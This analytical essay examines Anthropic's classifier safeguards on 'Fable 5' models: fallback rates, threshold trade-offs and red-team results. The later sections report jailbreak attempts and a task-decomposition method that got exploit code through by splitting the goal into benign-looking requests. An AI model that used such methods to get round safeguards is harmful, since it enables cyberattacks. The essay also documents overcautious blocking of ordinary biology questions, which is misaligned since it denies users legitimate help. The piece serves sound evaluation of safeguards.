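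The August change was more thorough. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and described benign uses in much more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The word "generally" allows for some loss of recall, and the announcement does not give the classifier's miss rate before or after the change.

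The 85% reduction mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's example of the blood pressure drug captopril shows why these topics are difficult. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash, and a request to do similar work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. If their requests are identical, neither a better threshold nor more training can separate them, so the operator has to know who is asking.

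### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 again described a probe that screens all traffic and a language model that makes the final decision. The probe is now described as escalating traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, rather than traffic it flags as suspicious, as on Fable 5. If the probe's task has changed and not just the wording, Anthropic's first stage now works more like OpenAI's topic classifier.

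The main policy change was to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version to work from. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin, which leads to more blocks. Overall, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5.

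These comparisons depend on how Anthropic collected the test data. For vulnerability searches, it sampled traffic using its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the results. If the sample contained only exchanges that a probe had flagged, it left out any misuse the probes missed, so the share of harmful searches that Fable 5.1 blocks would look too high. The false positive rate would also look too high, because the benign searches in such a sample would seem more suspicious than usual. For defensive coding, the sample came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, who may ask for different things than Fable's users.

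Anthropic also tested the classifiers on examples of prohibited and high-risk cyber use and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged essentially everything. A saturated test is reassuring about obvious misuse but can't show whether one version is better than another. The next version could miss twice as many well-disguised attacks and still score close to 100%.

When Fable 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This is probably the August improvement reported again. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same ones it had deployed with Fable 5, and a second 85% cut would have removed nearly 98% of the original fallbacks.

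Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives separate figures for the next version. In early testing on three of Anthropic's products, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If cyber and biology accounted for all the blocks, and cyber's share on Fable 5.1 was $c$, then

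$$0.60\,c + 0.40\,(1-c) = 0.55$$

which gives $c$ = 0.75. About three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would then have concerned cybersecurity. The percentages are rounded and other classifiers also block requests, so this is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that after the August update, most of the remaining interruptions affected programmers and security staff.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, Anthropic must have improved the classifiers and not just raised a threshold. Pogorelec's article doesn't report a miss rate for either version or mention whether a probe still screens the traffic.

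Flagged biology requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 5, but flagged cyber requests go to the older Opus 4.8. This may be because Opus 5 would give a flagged attacker much more help. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a working attack on Firefox in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5 and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. An operator who changes the fallback model should also reconsider the threshold, since a stronger fallback is less annoying for benign users but prevents less harm.

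### Measuring false alarms from outside

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's traffic, so they can't measure the false positive rate on it, but they can submit their own benign questions and count the fallbacks. In a small unsigned test from June 2026, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, including all 15 in high-school biology.

The overall rate in this test was 36%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 45%, and the 15 biology questions alone imply a true rate of at least about 78% for questions like them. The author's choice of subjects is a bigger problem than sampling error. A test with twice as many biology questions would have had a higher overall rate, and one made up of history questions would probably have had a much lower one. The 36% therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, which reflects what people asked.

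The result for high-school biology is more informative, because it shows that the launch threshold blocked questions far below any plausible danger. But Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology questions would fall back, so the test mainly confirmed that the safeguards worked as described. Outside high-school biology, the safeguards blocked 28 of 105 questions, or 27%. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many of those questions came from neighbouring subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. The test also predates the August update, so it does not describe later versions.

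A better outside test would be fairly simple, because Anthropic tells users when a fallback occurs and its API returns a reason for each block. Someone could publish a fixed set of benign questions, run it on each new version and report the results by subject. A few hundred questions per subject would be enough to detect an 85% reduction from 80% to 12%. Checking a false positive rate of 0.05% would still take hundreds of thousands of questions.

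### Tests of how many attacks get through

Testers have spent much more effort looking for missed attacks, but their results depend heavily on what each group was allowed to do. In the first count of a public reward programme, which ended on June 5, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past Fable-style cyber safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. They were attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same external classifier as Fable 5 but its own probe. A private programme on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

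The participants had no API access and could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could go back, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute made faster progress, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, they had extended it to tasks with several steps, although it did not reliably complete long ones. This roughly matches Anthropic's stated aim that the classifiers withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic expects to repair the weaknesses that people find, so the important measure is how quickly it can find and fix them.

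Some attacks on Fable 5.1 would have defeated any threshold on single exchanges. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Its testers split the work into requests that were individually defensive or educational and never showed the model the whole goal. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic's rules permitted the individual requests, so a lower threshold would have stopped this method only by also blocking legitimate work of the same kind. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, so the attack may have gained little.

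All these tests measure how hard it is for deliberate attackers to break the system on chosen tasks. None of them measures the share of real misuse that goes undetected. Google has not published this rate for its Gemini probes, and neither has Anthropic for any version of Fable. The rate is hard to estimate when misuse is rare, but Anthropic is better placed than most to try, because it keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days and can search it again when it learns of a new attack.

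### Was broad blocking justified?

Anthropic defends its June launch mainly by arguing that narrowing the biology classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, whereas broad blocking made it available immediately to people who did not need it for biology. The August update came 59 days after launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, other users would have gone about two months without access, although they lost nearly three weeks of that anyway because of the suspension. Anthropic also argues that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker help that was not available elsewhere, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

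The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the safeguards overeager but defends the decision. He argues that the practical alternative was for users to get Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%, so a biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than on the day before the launch. He still wants Anthropic to lower the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

The comparison with Opus applies best to people using Anthropic's apps. If a company moved an automated process to Fable 5 through the API, the process could stop at a refusal where Opus would have continued. Biologists were also worse off relative to competitors and colleagues in other fields who now had a better model.

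Critics can argue that the blocking was too broad, since answering a high-school biology question gives a weapon maker nothing that a textbook would not. Anthropic's August result supports this criticism. If the new classifier still catches nearly all the dangerous requests, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks prevented very little. Anthropic can reply that it did not have the better classifier in June, and that raising the old one's threshold might have let through dangerous requests along with the harmless ones.

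Reviewers could settle much of this disagreement by reading a random sample of the requests that only the enlarged margin blocked and estimating how many were harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful, Anthropic's choice would look sensible to anyone who thinks a missed biological attack is thousands of times as bad as an unwanted fallback. Many of the same people would side with the critics if the rate were one in ten million. Anthropic has released neither this estimate nor the number of requests that fell in the margin.
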